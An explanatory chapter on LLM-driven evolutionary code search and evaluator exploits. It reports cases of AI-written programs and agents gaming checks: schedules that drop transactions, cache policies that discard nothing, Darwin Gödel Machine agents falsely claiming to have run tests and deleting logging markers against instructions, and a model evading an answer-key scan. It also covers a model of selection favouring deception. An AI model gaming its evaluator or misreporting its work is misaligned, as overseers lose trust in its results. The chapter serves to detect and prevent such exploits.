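The archive can also help keep old faults out. SELM's graveyard blocks only exact names, so the same bad advice can return under a new name, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A code library can do better by saving the inputs that made a retired program fail and adding them to the tests for new candidates. The tests then reject any program that fails on those inputs, whatever its name, but still admit a corrected version.

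## Recognising programs that exploit the evaluator

A program can pass many evaluations and have many users without doing its job. An *exploit* is a program that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task. The evaluator may omit a check, accept a figure from the program without verifying it, or measure something other than what its designers wanted.

New test items expose the lucky scores behind the winner's curse, but not exploits. If a scheduler reports its own busy share to the evaluator and always reports 100%, it will score 100% on any number of new days, and each day will make it look more trustworthy.

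An ordinary bug usually lowers a program's score or leaves it unchanged, so selection doesn't favour it. A bug becomes an exploit when it raises the program's score. The same bug can therefore be ordinary under one evaluator and an exploit under another.

A program can exploit its evaluator without anyone intending it, as GenProg showed long before language models wrote code. GenProg repaired faulty programs by making random edits and keeping the versions that passed more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes two of its exploits. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, but the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed, as in the earlier example of an incomplete specification. In the other, the tests compared the program's output with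 a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched. Anyone who looked at the output would have noticed both exploits.

### How one exploit fills a population

Exploits can be very rare among new candidates and still dominate a search. Suppose a search draws each parent at random from its ten best programs, and a candidate appears that outranks every honest program through a flaw. Suppose also that 80% of its children keep the exploit. With *k* exploits in the top ten, the chance that the next candidate is another one is 0.8 × *k*/10, so the average wait for it is 12.5/*k* candidates. The average time for exploits to fill the top ten is

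12.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) ≈ 35 candidates

From then on, every parent is an exploit, and so are about 80% of new candidates. The search has also lost the legitimate programs it could have gone back to. Islands slow this down only until the exploit migrates or a reset copies it to an empty island.

Keeping the best of many runs has a similar effect. If 5% of runs find an exploit, a researcher who does one run probably won't see it. With 40 runs, the chance that at least one finds it is 87%, and that run will be kept as the best.

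### Three transactions out of 300

A case from 2026 shows both effects. Databases process transactions, such as bank transfers, and two transactions that need the same record can't always run at once. A good order avoids these conflicts and reduces the *makespan*, the total time to finish. In a benchmark task, a program receives three workloads of 100 transactions each and returns an order for each workload. Its score is

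1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on this task with GPT-5 mini, giving each system 40 runs of 200 candidates. EvoX's best program had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277, nearly five times as much.

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 99. The evaluator's validity check tested only whether the returned list was a permutation of its own transactions, so a list with a single transaction passed. This exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs.

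OpenEvolve's best program was harder to catch. It completed two workloads but dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third, which gave a makespan of about 200 and a score of 4,973. This score was only 13% above EvoX's legitimate result. An exploit that skips a little of the work can produce a believable score like this one, whereas a score five times the previous best invites suspicion. Counting the scheduled transactions would have caught both programs.

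In a follow-up in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-ran the winning programs and checked whether they had done the work. In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. In three runs, every program in the upper part of the archive used the exploit, so the researchers had no legitimate program there to use instead and left those runs out.

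They also checked the other tasks in the benchmark. The Cloudcast task is to plan how to copy data to several cloud regions cheaply, and the PRISM task is to schedule requests to language models. The remaining two are geometry problems.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
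| Cloudcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the geometry problems check the answer itself, for example by rejecting any solution with a point outside the triangle. The same systems and model produced all the programs, so the pattern suggests that exploits depend heavily on the evaluator, although two tasks are a small sample. For PRISM, the logs recorded how many requests each program answered, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the bad programs without rerunning anything.

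The underpriced Cloudcast plans were the hardest to detect. The simulator calculated the price from connection data that the program submitted, instead of the real network's data. These plans delivered everything, so they passed a check for missing data, and a second run gave the same false price. Only comparing the submitted network with the real one revealed the problem.

The researchers also checked 118 winning transaction-scheduling programs from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all of them placed every transaction. This doesn't show that Gemini is less prone to exploits, because a difference of three runs could easily be chance. Three of Gemini's winning programs on Cloudcast misreported their price.

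### Other exploits and the signs that exposed them

A score suspiciously close to the ceiling can reveal that a program is exploiting the evaluator. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the tokens that seem least important. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies and tested them at a setting where they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on a retrieval benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache and 84.6 for the best legitimate policy. Discarding most of the cache should have lowered the score by more than 0.1 points, so the researchers checked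 which tokens the policies kept and found that they had discarded none.

The cause was a missing slice. A policy reorders the tokens so that the *k* most important come last, then returns only those with `[-k:]`. The language model had written a version without the slice, which returned the whole list. This ordinary-looking mistake became an exploit because the evaluator did not check the list's length.

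After Poudel and colleagues restored the slice, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The drop to 27.0 makes sense because a policy that keeps every token gets the same score however badly it ranks them, so once the exploit had spread, selection no longer favoured good rankings.

In a longer run, an exploit displaced real progress. By candidate 1,073, the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded. By candidate 1,264, a policy without the slice had replaced it as the best, with a score of 95.6, and the search did not keep the legitimate one. This time, the slice was missing from a part of the program that the researchers had marked as off limits. But the marks were only comments in the code. The standard prompt didn't mention them, and OpenEvolve didn't enforce them when it applied edits.

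Some large language models consist of many smaller networks called experts, each of which processes some of the tokens. A balancing program spreads copies of the experts over the processors so that none is overloaded. Cheng and colleagues scored these programs partly on the average load divided by the highest load. One program did well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The few that remained were easy to balance, but the model would have lost most of its parts. Counting the experts still in use immediately reveals this loss, which the ratio does not measure.

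Other exploits in the same research removed constraints. One program deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on as if there were no limit. Another, on an earlier version of Cloudcast, cut its costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could only make limited edits.

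*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved programs that reconstruct the early universe from the way matter is spread out today. At first, fitness was the correlation between the reconstruction and the truth, averaged evenly over all distance scales. The search found programs that gave up a lot of accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones. With ten scales, for example, a program could lose 0.30 on the largest, gain 0.05 on each of the other nine and raise its average by 0.015. The researchers called the resulting programs scientifically useless because the signal they wanted is mostly at large scales.

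The evaluator calculated exactly what its designers had asked for and was missing no checks, so inspecting the code for tricks would have found nothing. The problem was visible in the results for individual scales, but only to someone who knew which scales mattered.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that writes kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders who ran the published code soon found that one kernel, reported to be about 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower. The evaluator compared the kernel's output with a correct answer, but the kernel could pass by reusing memory that still held that answer from the reference program. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check. The claimed 150-fold speedup was itself a warning sign,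 because standard kernels are already well optimised and rarely leave room for such a large gain.

An agent's report of what it did may not match the log. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can call tools, including ones that test their code, but some claimed to have run tests when they had not. The language model had written text that looked like a test result, and later steps treated it as proof that the code worked. To reduce false reports, the system's designers started a search that scored agents using markers the software added to the log whenever an agent used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change it. The score alone did not distinguish this from a real improvement. The designers found it by reading the saved history of code changes.

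### Three more forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes three forms of the law besides the regressional one, and these help explain exploits.

In the *extremal* form, a better score means a better result in ordinary cases but not at the extremes. Among schedules that include every transaction, a shorter makespan means a better schedule, but the shortest makespans belong to schedules that leave transactions out. A researcher who tested the score on ordinary programs would find that it worked well, because ordinary programs don't skip 99 transactions out of 100. A longer search is more likely to find programs for which the score fails.

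In the *causal* form, the optimiser changes the score without changing how well the goal is met. A Cloudcast plan normally gets a low price by using cheap connections. The exploit instead submitted false prices for the connections, which lowered the bill but not the actual cost. Removing the log markers worked the same way. It disabled the detector that penalises false reports, which raised the score without making the reports more accurate.

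In the *adversarial* form, another agent uses the selection rule to pursue its own goal. A company that wants more orders, for instance, might design a product to pass a safety test without making it safer. None of the evolved programs described above clearly fits this form. A schedule has no goals, and even the agent that removed the log markers could have come from a search that tried many edits and kept whatever scored well. However, a capable model that reads the evaluator's code could deliberately look for a flaw. Rajan's audit of test suites showed that models can do this when asked. A deliberate attempt should need far fewer candidates than a chance discovery.

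A single exploit may fit more than one form. The schedule with three transactions is extreme, but it arguably also shortened the makespan without good scheduling. The forms are more useful for predicting where a score will fail than for classifying failures afterwards.

### A model of AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what selection does in the long run when AI programs write their own successors. The programs form an endless tree. Program *m* produces successor *n* with probability *Q*ₙₘ, which depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. People don't control *Q*, but they do control fitness *f*ₘ, the amount of computation that they give to the program's descendants. If *y*ₙ(*t*) is the quantity of program *n* in generation *t*, then

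*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

The quantities can grow without limit, so the relevant measure is each program's share of the total. Biological models usually allow mutations to reverse, but here each program can appear only once, because a system that redesigns itself is very unlikely to return to an earlier version.

A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the geometric mean over generations of its descendants' average fitness. Suppose one lineage has an average fitness of 2 in every generation, and another alternates between 3 and 1. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2, but the second grows by a factor of only √3 ≈ 1.73 per generation on average, so its size relative to the first shrinks towards zero.

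The model's basic assumptions allow every program to produce a slightly worse successor, so fitness could fall to zero. Harris rules this out by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself, which keeps the gains already made. The population's fitness then approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach.

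If exploits are in the tree, the highest reachable value may belong to one of them. We can use an intermediate result in the paper to estimate how easily an exploit would take over. If each program in a lineage has at least a probability η of producing a successor that is no less fit, a program of fitness *f* has a lineage exponent of at least η*f*. Set the fitness of the best full schedule to 1, so that the exploit's three-transaction schedule has a fitness of 21,277/4,386 = 4.85. Lineages without exploits can't grow faster than 1 per generation, so the exploit's lineage takes over if η × 4.85 is greater than 1. For that, only about 21% of its successors need to keep the exploit or improve on it.

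The result about deception applies when fitness and benefit to people are different. Let *u* be a program's real usefulness and *d* the extra fitness it gains by seeming more useful than it is, so that

*f* = *u* + *d*

Harris shows that evolution then selects for both qualities. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, explains why. The change in average deception from one generation to the next is

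[Var(*d*) + Cov(*u*, *d*)] / average fitness + the average change in *d* that rewriting introduces

The variance is never negative, so selection raises deception whenever programs differ in it, unless the more useful programs are so much less deceptive that the negative covariance outweighs the variance.

Suppose half the programs have usefulness 1.0 and no deception, and the other half have usefulness 0.9 and deception 0.3. The deceptive programs have a fitness of 1.2, so if children resemble their parents, their share rises from 50% to 55% in one generation. Average deception rises from 0.150 to 0.164, while average usefulness falls from 0.950 to 0.945. Even if the deceptive programs start at 1% of the population, they make up 71% after 30 generations.

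"Deception" here means anything that adds to fitness without adding to usefulness. Harris considers attributing intentions to the programs unhelpful in this setting, so the result applies to a missing slice as well as to an agent that lies. The harm also depends on how bad a program can be. If usefulness has a lower limit, it settles at its value at maximum fitness. Without such a limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even as fitness reaches its maximum.

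The model only partly fits current systems. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a separate language model writes the successors to an evolved scheduler. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer, since its agents edit their own code, but the language model inside them stays fixed. Human control of fitness is realistic, and so is some form of locked copy, because most searches save their best program. The model also treats shares of the population as smooth averages, but in a real run with 200 candidates, a program with a new exploit could be lost by chance before it produced any descendants.

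The model also assumes that AI systems don't communicate or adjust their designs in response to what people or other systems do. This excludes the clearest case of adversarial Goodhart, in which a system detects a stricter test and changes its successors to pass it. The result about deception doesn't depend on such a system, so selection could favour deception even among programs that never anticipate how people will judge them. More capable systems might also adapt to the people testing them, and the model can't be used to predict what would happen then.

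Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on objective tasks with bounded scores instead of on human judgement, which would prevent programs from gaining fitness by persuading a judge. However, the evolved programs exploited both the makespan score and the retrieval benchmark, even though both were objective and bounded. An objective score can still be exploited because it depends on what the designers remembered to check.

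### When the writing model trains on the scores

In most searches, an exploit disappears when the run ends. If the system also trains its language model on the scores, as EvoTune does, the model might carry the exploit into later work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests a mild version of this.

The study trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 250 short Python tasks. The model wrote eight programs for each task, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. One version of the model earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task. The other had to pass about 105 additional tests per task instead. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the five random starting points and the 400 training steps. The researcher fixed the main comparison in advance and later repeated the experiment with two other small models.

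Programs that pass the original tests but fail the additional ones are suspect, although only about half of those that earned a reward turned out to be wrong. If the model were learning to exploit the weak tests, the share of its rewarded programs that were suspect should have grown during training. That share was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. It also did not grow when training continued to 800 steps.

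The model trained on weak tests was also hardly worse at programming. On 292 tasks outside the training set, all graded with additional tests, it scored 0.2 percentage points lower than the other version. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin the study had chosen. But the model's training reward was 8.4 points higher, so the weak tests mainly made progress look better than it was.

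The weak tests appear to have let through mistakes that the models already made before training, and training didn't noticeably teach them new ones. Before training, the researcher drew 16 programs per task from the original model and recorded what share of the passing ones were suspect. Tasks with a higher share also tended to produce more suspect rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also looked at 11 persistent errors across the three untrained models. For 9 of them, the wrong answer was at least as common among suspect programs before training as after it.

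The reward rule explains part of this. When a correct program and a wrong one from the same group both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one over the correct one. It favours wrong programs only when every passing program in a group is suspect. That happened in about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, so training did reinforce wrong code to some extent.

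There is weaker evidence of harm on particular tasks. On 47 of the outside tasks, where the original tests were known to be weak, the model trained on weak tests scored 1.6 points lower. This comparison was unplanned, five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the other two models did not clearly show the same effect.

These results are reassuring only for small models, short training and pass-or-fail rewards. An evolutionary search usually has graded scores, and an exploit can score higher than any legitimate program, as the schedule with three transactions did. This experiment didn't test training on such scores, which would directly favour the exploit. More worryingly, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on its programming tests also behaved badly in unrelated situations.

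## Preventing exploits and auditing the survivors

A few lines of code would have stopped many of the exploits above, for instance by counting the transactions in a schedule or the tokens left in a cache. Nobody thinks of every check in advance, so a search also needs safeguards while it runs and an audit of its best programs afterwards.

### Before the search

An *invariant* is a condition that every valid output must satisfy, however good or bad the program is. For the job scheduler, the engineers might write down these:

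- At the end of the day, every job in the log is finished, running or waiting, and no job counts twice.
- No machine ever holds more work than its processors and memory allow.
- Each finished job received the processor time that the log lists for it.

A schedule that breaks any of these invariants scores minus infinity, even if the cluster looks busy. The evaluators for the two geometry problems without exploits work this way. Oved and colleagues also recommend storing one such figure for every candidate, such as the number of transactions it scheduled. This would have saved them from rerunning programs later. But a list of invariants covers only what the engineers thought of. For example, a scheduler that makes every large job wait until evening satisfies all three.

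The candidate should also compute as little of its own score as possible. The scheduling function only needs to return a number for each job and machine, while the simulator places the jobs, keeps the time and adds up the busy processors. Even so, a Python function that receives a job's record can change it, so a candidate could raise the number of processors a job requests and make the cluster look busier. Giving the function a copy of the record prevents this.

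The evaluator's code, the right answers and the held-out data should be kept where the candidate can't read or change them. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes training a model to write machine-learning programs, sets up 5,758 tasks this way, each with a public folder for the data and a private one for the answers. The candidate runs in an isolated container and produces a file of predictions, which separate code scores. This protects the answers, but it can't ensure that the predictions come from real work. In early experiments, small models learned to submit a shuffled copy of the sample file that shows the required format.

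Separation is harder when the model needs the answers to do its job. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) tested how well nine models could improve an agent's harness. To diagnose failures, each model could read the agent's logs, the expected answers and the scores on 160 validation tasks, but it could write only to the harness and a scratch folder. The agent attempted the tasks in a different sandbox, with a read-only copy of the harness, an empty workspace and task files without answers or scoring information. The scoring code stayed outside both sandboxes.

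A model that had read answers could still copy them into the harness, because the harness is the one thing it must be able to change. Those answers would be useless on the 448 held-out tasks. The researchers used these tasks only after freezing the harness and returned none of the results to the model.

### During the search

If the model is allowed to change only certain blocks of a file, the search system has to enforce that limit. OpenEvolve didn't, which is how one of the cache exploits got into locked code. A safer system takes only the text inside the marked blocks from the model's reply and pastes it into a clean copy of the file, which discards any other change. It can also compare the rest of the reply with the original and log any differences, to catch attempts to edit the evaluator.

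Cheng and colleagues recommend such restrictions because they saw more and subtler exploits with full rewrites than with diffs. They also advise stating the correctness rules in the prompt, which in their experience was crucial to preventing exploits. But the model may not follow the rules, so the evaluator still has to check that programs follow them.

Even when edits are restricted to permitted blocks, a line inside one can replace one of the simulator's functions while the program runs, without changing the file on disk. Running the candidate in a separate process prevents this. The restriction also does not prevent exploits that need no forbidden edit, such as returning a schedule with three transactions. AlphaEvolve also did worse in its designers' tests when it could not change the whole file.

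A reviewer can also inspect candidates as they arrive. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which one coding agent writes each candidate and a second agent reads it after scoring. The second agent decides whether the code solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and Vesper bars candidates judged to be exploits from becoming parents.

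The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens, and in half of the settings the agents could look up past attempts in a database:

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Candidates flagged | Best valid score, with second agent | Best valid score, without |
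|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The best valid scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the second agent improved the stronger model's results. The inspections also used part of the budget, and the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer candidates with them than without. The paper reports no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so some flagged candidates may have been legitimate.

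The researchers also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models and one task are weak evidence for that. The second agent always ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so in half the settings it inspected code written by the same model and might have shared that model's blind spots. However, the smaller model produced no impossible scores even without a second agent, so its 0% is probably roughly correct.

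The stronger model's top score without the second agent was above 10 billion, which is impossible. The circles' total area, πΣ*r*², can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. An evaluator that rejected higher scores would have blocked this exploit without a second agent, though it would have accepted a false score of 2.7. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 when they compared the runs.

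Evo-Bench combined fixed rules with a model's judgement. Some of its tasks require web searches, so Huang and colleagues could not block internet access, even though a model might find the benchmark's answers online. They scanned all output from the web and shell tools for known signs of answer keys, and gave zero to any attempt with a confirmed match. A model then audited the complete logs of every run, because a scan for fixed patterns misses paraphrased or encoded answers. The audit found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scan. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated MiniMax M3's result. They do not estimate how many violations the audit missed.

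### After the search

Some exploits will get through, so the leading programs need an independent rerun before anyone uses them. Oved and colleagues went through each run's candidates in the order they appeared and reran a program only if its recorded score beat the best score that had already passed the check. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. That number is plausible, because if 200 different scores came in random order, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9 of them would set a new record. An exploit that spreads makes the audit longer, because each copy scores above the best valid program and needs its own rerun.

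Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score on transaction scheduling was 5.06 times that of the best program the same model wrote without evolution. After the audit, it was 1.02 times as high. The underpriced Cloudcast plans showed that rerunning a program under the original evaluator isn't enough. An independent check has to recalculate the score from the original data. The programs must also still run, and seven of the 120 winning Cloudcast programs did not.

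Finding an exploit at the top leaves the question of what else in the population to trust. Suppose the scheduler's engineers forgot to copy the job records, and one candidate raised its score by changing them. They write a second simulator that reads every job from the original log, and rerun the programs:

| Program | Parent | Recorded score | Score on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Starting program | 81% | 81% |
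| 52 | 14 | 84% | 84% |
| 90 | 52 | 93% | 79% |
| 118 | 90 | 95% | 78% |
| 126 | 90 | 86% | 86% |
| 131 | 118 | 96% | 77% |

They could then clean up the population like this:

1. Walk back from the leader. Program 131 falls from 96% to 77% on the rerun, and its ancestors 118 and 90 also fail. Program 52 keeps its score, so it is the last valid ancestor.
2. Read the change from 52 to 90. It contains the line that alters the job records.
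3. Bar program 90 and all its descendants from becoming parents, then rerun them. Program 126 has lost the bad line and scores 86%, so it can return.
4. Repair the evaluator and confirm that it now rejects program 90 but still accepts program 52.
5. Score every remaining program again and restart the search from the best of them.

Deleting all the descendants without rerunning them would have thrown away the best legitimate scheduler. But a program that passes the rerun may still contain an exploit that the rerun doesn't trigger, so engineers should also search the reinstated code for the offending line.

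To find where an exploit first appeared in a long lineage, auditors can test the middle ancestor and keep halving the range, which takes about six reruns for 60 ancestors. This works only if every program after the first appearance still has the exploit. If it disappeared and later returned, the search may identify the return instead.

The clean-up also depends on complete records. A program can pick up an exploit from a program shown in its prompt as inspiration, so the log should list everything in each prompt as well as the parent. In CodeEvolve, the walk back through a program's ancestors would end at the first one copied from another subpopulation. If a system saves only its best programs, an exploit may have pushed out every valid ancestor, so saving every candidate is safer.

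### Tests that evolve with the programs

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as programs learn to pass it. One remedy is to evolve the tests too, rewarding those that expose faults. Daniel Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, tried this on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The shortest known network for sorting any 16 numbers had 60 steps. Evolving only the networks produced one with 65 steps, and evolving the tests as well reduced this to 61.

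Early networks soon sorted most inputs correctly, so random tests rarely exposed their remaining faults. The evolving tests concentrated on the inputs that the current networks got wrong. There was no risk of scoring an output wrongly, because anyone can check whether a list is in order.

Language models can now write whole tests, including the expected answers. CoCoEvo, a system from 2025, evolves programs and tests together from a problem description and a function header, without any human-written tests. This is useful when no tests exist, but the programs and tests can end up sharing the same mistake. Suppose the task is to count the days from one date to another, and six of ten programs wrongly count both end dates. If six of ten tests contain the same mistake, the wrong programs pass six tests and the correct ones pass four. If the search also gives higher scores to tests that most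 programs pass, it discards the correct tests too. Soon only wrong programs and wrong tests remain, and every program passes every test. Shared mistakes are likely when one model writes both the programs and the tests.

Rewarding tests for making programs fail favors impossible tests, because every program fails them. An alternative is to score a test by *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of programs that pass it. The score is highest when half the programs pass and zero when all pass or all fail, so impossible tests earn nothing. A wrong test can still get the top score if half the programs pass it.

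The two sides therefore need a fixed reference, such as a set of cases that people have checked. Keeping old tests also helps, because programs can lose an ability once no current test requires it.

For the scheduler, it would be safer to evolve only the inputs. A language model could write difficult days, and the simulator would calculate how well each scheduler handled them. The engineers could exclude impossible days by keeping only those on which a slow but thorough planner can meet every deadline. The remaining days would be harder than real ones, so the engineers could not use them to estimate the scheduler's reliability in ordinary use. These days also would not expose the altered job records, because that exploit works on any day.

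### When the detector becomes part of the score

The main objection to detecting exploits during a search is that the detector becomes part of the fitness function. Candidates survive by scoring well without being flagged, so selection favours exploits the detector misses.

Even a small miss rate matters. Vesper's second agent flagged an average of 92 candidates per run with the stronger model and the database. If all of those were exploits and the agent missed 2% of exploits, a run would contain about 94 of them, and the chance that at least one went undetected would be about 85%. An undetected exploit could become a parent, and its children would probably go undetected too.

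*Frontis-MA1* explicitly makes the detector part of the score. A language model reads each program before it runs, and flagged programs get a reward of −0.5, while valid scores get rewards between 0 and 1. Training on these rewards should discourage the exploits that the detector catches and encourage any it misses. The paper doesn't measure how often each happens.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using another language model's verdict on each answer as the only reward. The judges sometimes accepted empty answers that solved nothing, and the researchers tracked 14 kinds of these. Before training, they calculated each kind's *exposure*:

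exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*

Here *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is the share of the model's answers that are of this kind, and *a* is the share of those that the judge accepts. A flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time matters little if it appears in one of every 10,000 answers, because the judge then accepts 0.09 such answers per 1,000 written. A flaw that the judge accepts 20% of the time leads to two accepted answers per 1,000 if it appears in one of every 100.

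The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Someone who tests only the judge may therefore focus on the wrong flaw. A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

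Blocking known flaws one at a time did little to delay exploitation. In two further runs of 300 steps each, the researchers blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first. The model then began exploiting a different flaw, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where correct answers are rare, so an accepted empty answer stands out more from the rest of its group. A search that has stopped finding real improvements may be vulnerable for a similar reason.

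These results come from an artificial situation. The original model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so the researchers first trained it on examples of them. Three comparison runs without those examples showed no exploitation. The study also used reinforcement learning, which needs many rewarded answers to change a model's behaviour, whereas an evolutionary search can copy a single high-scoring program immediately. The timing would therefore be different, but the formula should still help predict which exploit an evolutionary search will find first, because a candidate has to be written and accepted before it can spread.

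The objection has little force against a sound invariant. If the simulator itself counts the finished jobs, a candidate can't gain by merely appearing to finish them. Such checks belong in the selection rule. Detectors that rely on judgement, such as a language model's opinion of the code, are better used to flag candidates for human review.

The engineers should also keep some checks out of selection altogether and use them rarely. Suppose a reserved check misses 5% of exploits. A single exploit then has a 5% chance of passing, but if the engineers submit up to 20 different exploits in turn until one passes, the chance that one gets through is 64%, assuming the misses are independent.

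Evo-Bench limited both kinds of use by allowing at most 20 validation scores per run and one held-out evaluation at the end. Huang and colleagues published the final harness's validation and held-out scores for three of the weaker models. The held-out scores were 3.5, 6.0 and 7.2 points lower. The drop was largest for the model that had gone back to its best-scoring version, as the winner's curse would predict, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

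If the engineers wait until the end of the run to audit, an exploit can fill the population early and waste the rest of the run. They could instead apply a reserved check to the leading program at a few fixed points, stopping the search if the program fails but never using the result in the ranking or the prompt. If they repair the evaluator in response to a failure, that check has influenced the search, so the new run needs a different one.

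A reserved check also needs different failure modes from the evaluator. The second simulator in the scheduler example caught the exploit because it read the jobs from the original log. If it had taken them from the first simulator's output, it would have used the altered records and confirmed the 96%.

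## Checking whether evolution earned its cost

A program that passes the audit may be a real improvement, but the same model might have written an equally good one without evolution. Suppose an evolutionary search raises the share of a cluster in use from 78% to 86%. If the engineers had asked the model for a thousand schedulers from scratch and kept the best, they might have reached 85%. Evolution would then account for only one of the eight percentage points gained.

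*Independent sampling* provides this comparison by sending the model the same prompt repeatedly, never showing it an earlier program, and keeping the best result. The comparison is fair if both sides have the same model, task description, evaluator and budget. Researchers often leave this comparison out. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on an equal budget.

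### What a candidate costs

Papers that do make the comparison usually give both sides the same number of candidates. This favours evolution, because an evolved candidate uses more tokens. Oved and colleagues measured the difference from the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5 mini. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution therefore gets about six times the token budget.

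Most of the extra tokens come from the prompt, which contains the current program and others from the archive. These programs tend to grow, so later candidates use more tokens than earlier ones. Evolutionary systems also retry failed calls and make extra calls to steer the search. One call in an evolutionary search still used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as one sampling call, so counting calls instead of candidates doesn't make the comparison equal. Counting candidates also distorts comparisons between evolutionary systems. On one task, the highest token use per candidate was 1.9 times the lowest.

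Tokens are an imperfect measure too. Providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and an evolutionary search makes the model read a lot, so a comparison in dollars would probably be kinder to evolution. Token counts also leave out the cost of running the programs. If *m*ₑ and *m*ₛ are the model's cost for an evolved and a sampled candidate, and *v* is the cost of evaluating either one, then sampling gets

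(*m*ₑ + *v*) / (*m*ₛ + *v*)

times as many candidates for the same money. Suppose *m*ₑ is 6 cents and *m*ₛ is 1 cent. With free evaluation, sampling gets six times as many candidates. If each evaluation costs 10 cents, it gets about 1.5 times as many, and at a dollar per evaluation only 1.05 times. Counting candidates is therefore reasonable when evaluation takes hours on expensive chips, as it sometimes does for AlphaEvolve, but misleading when it takes a second.

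### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, published in February 2026, made the comparison in dollars. Besides the agent scaffolds described earlier, it covered nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method and problem. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. The researchers compared three methods:

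- ShinkaEvolve, which ran for 500 to 800 generations of one program each.
- Independent sampling, which produced about 2,000 programs.
- Sequential sampling, which writes 20 programs, then shows the model three of those that ran, chosen at random, and asks for 20 more. It starts again from scratch after ten generations.

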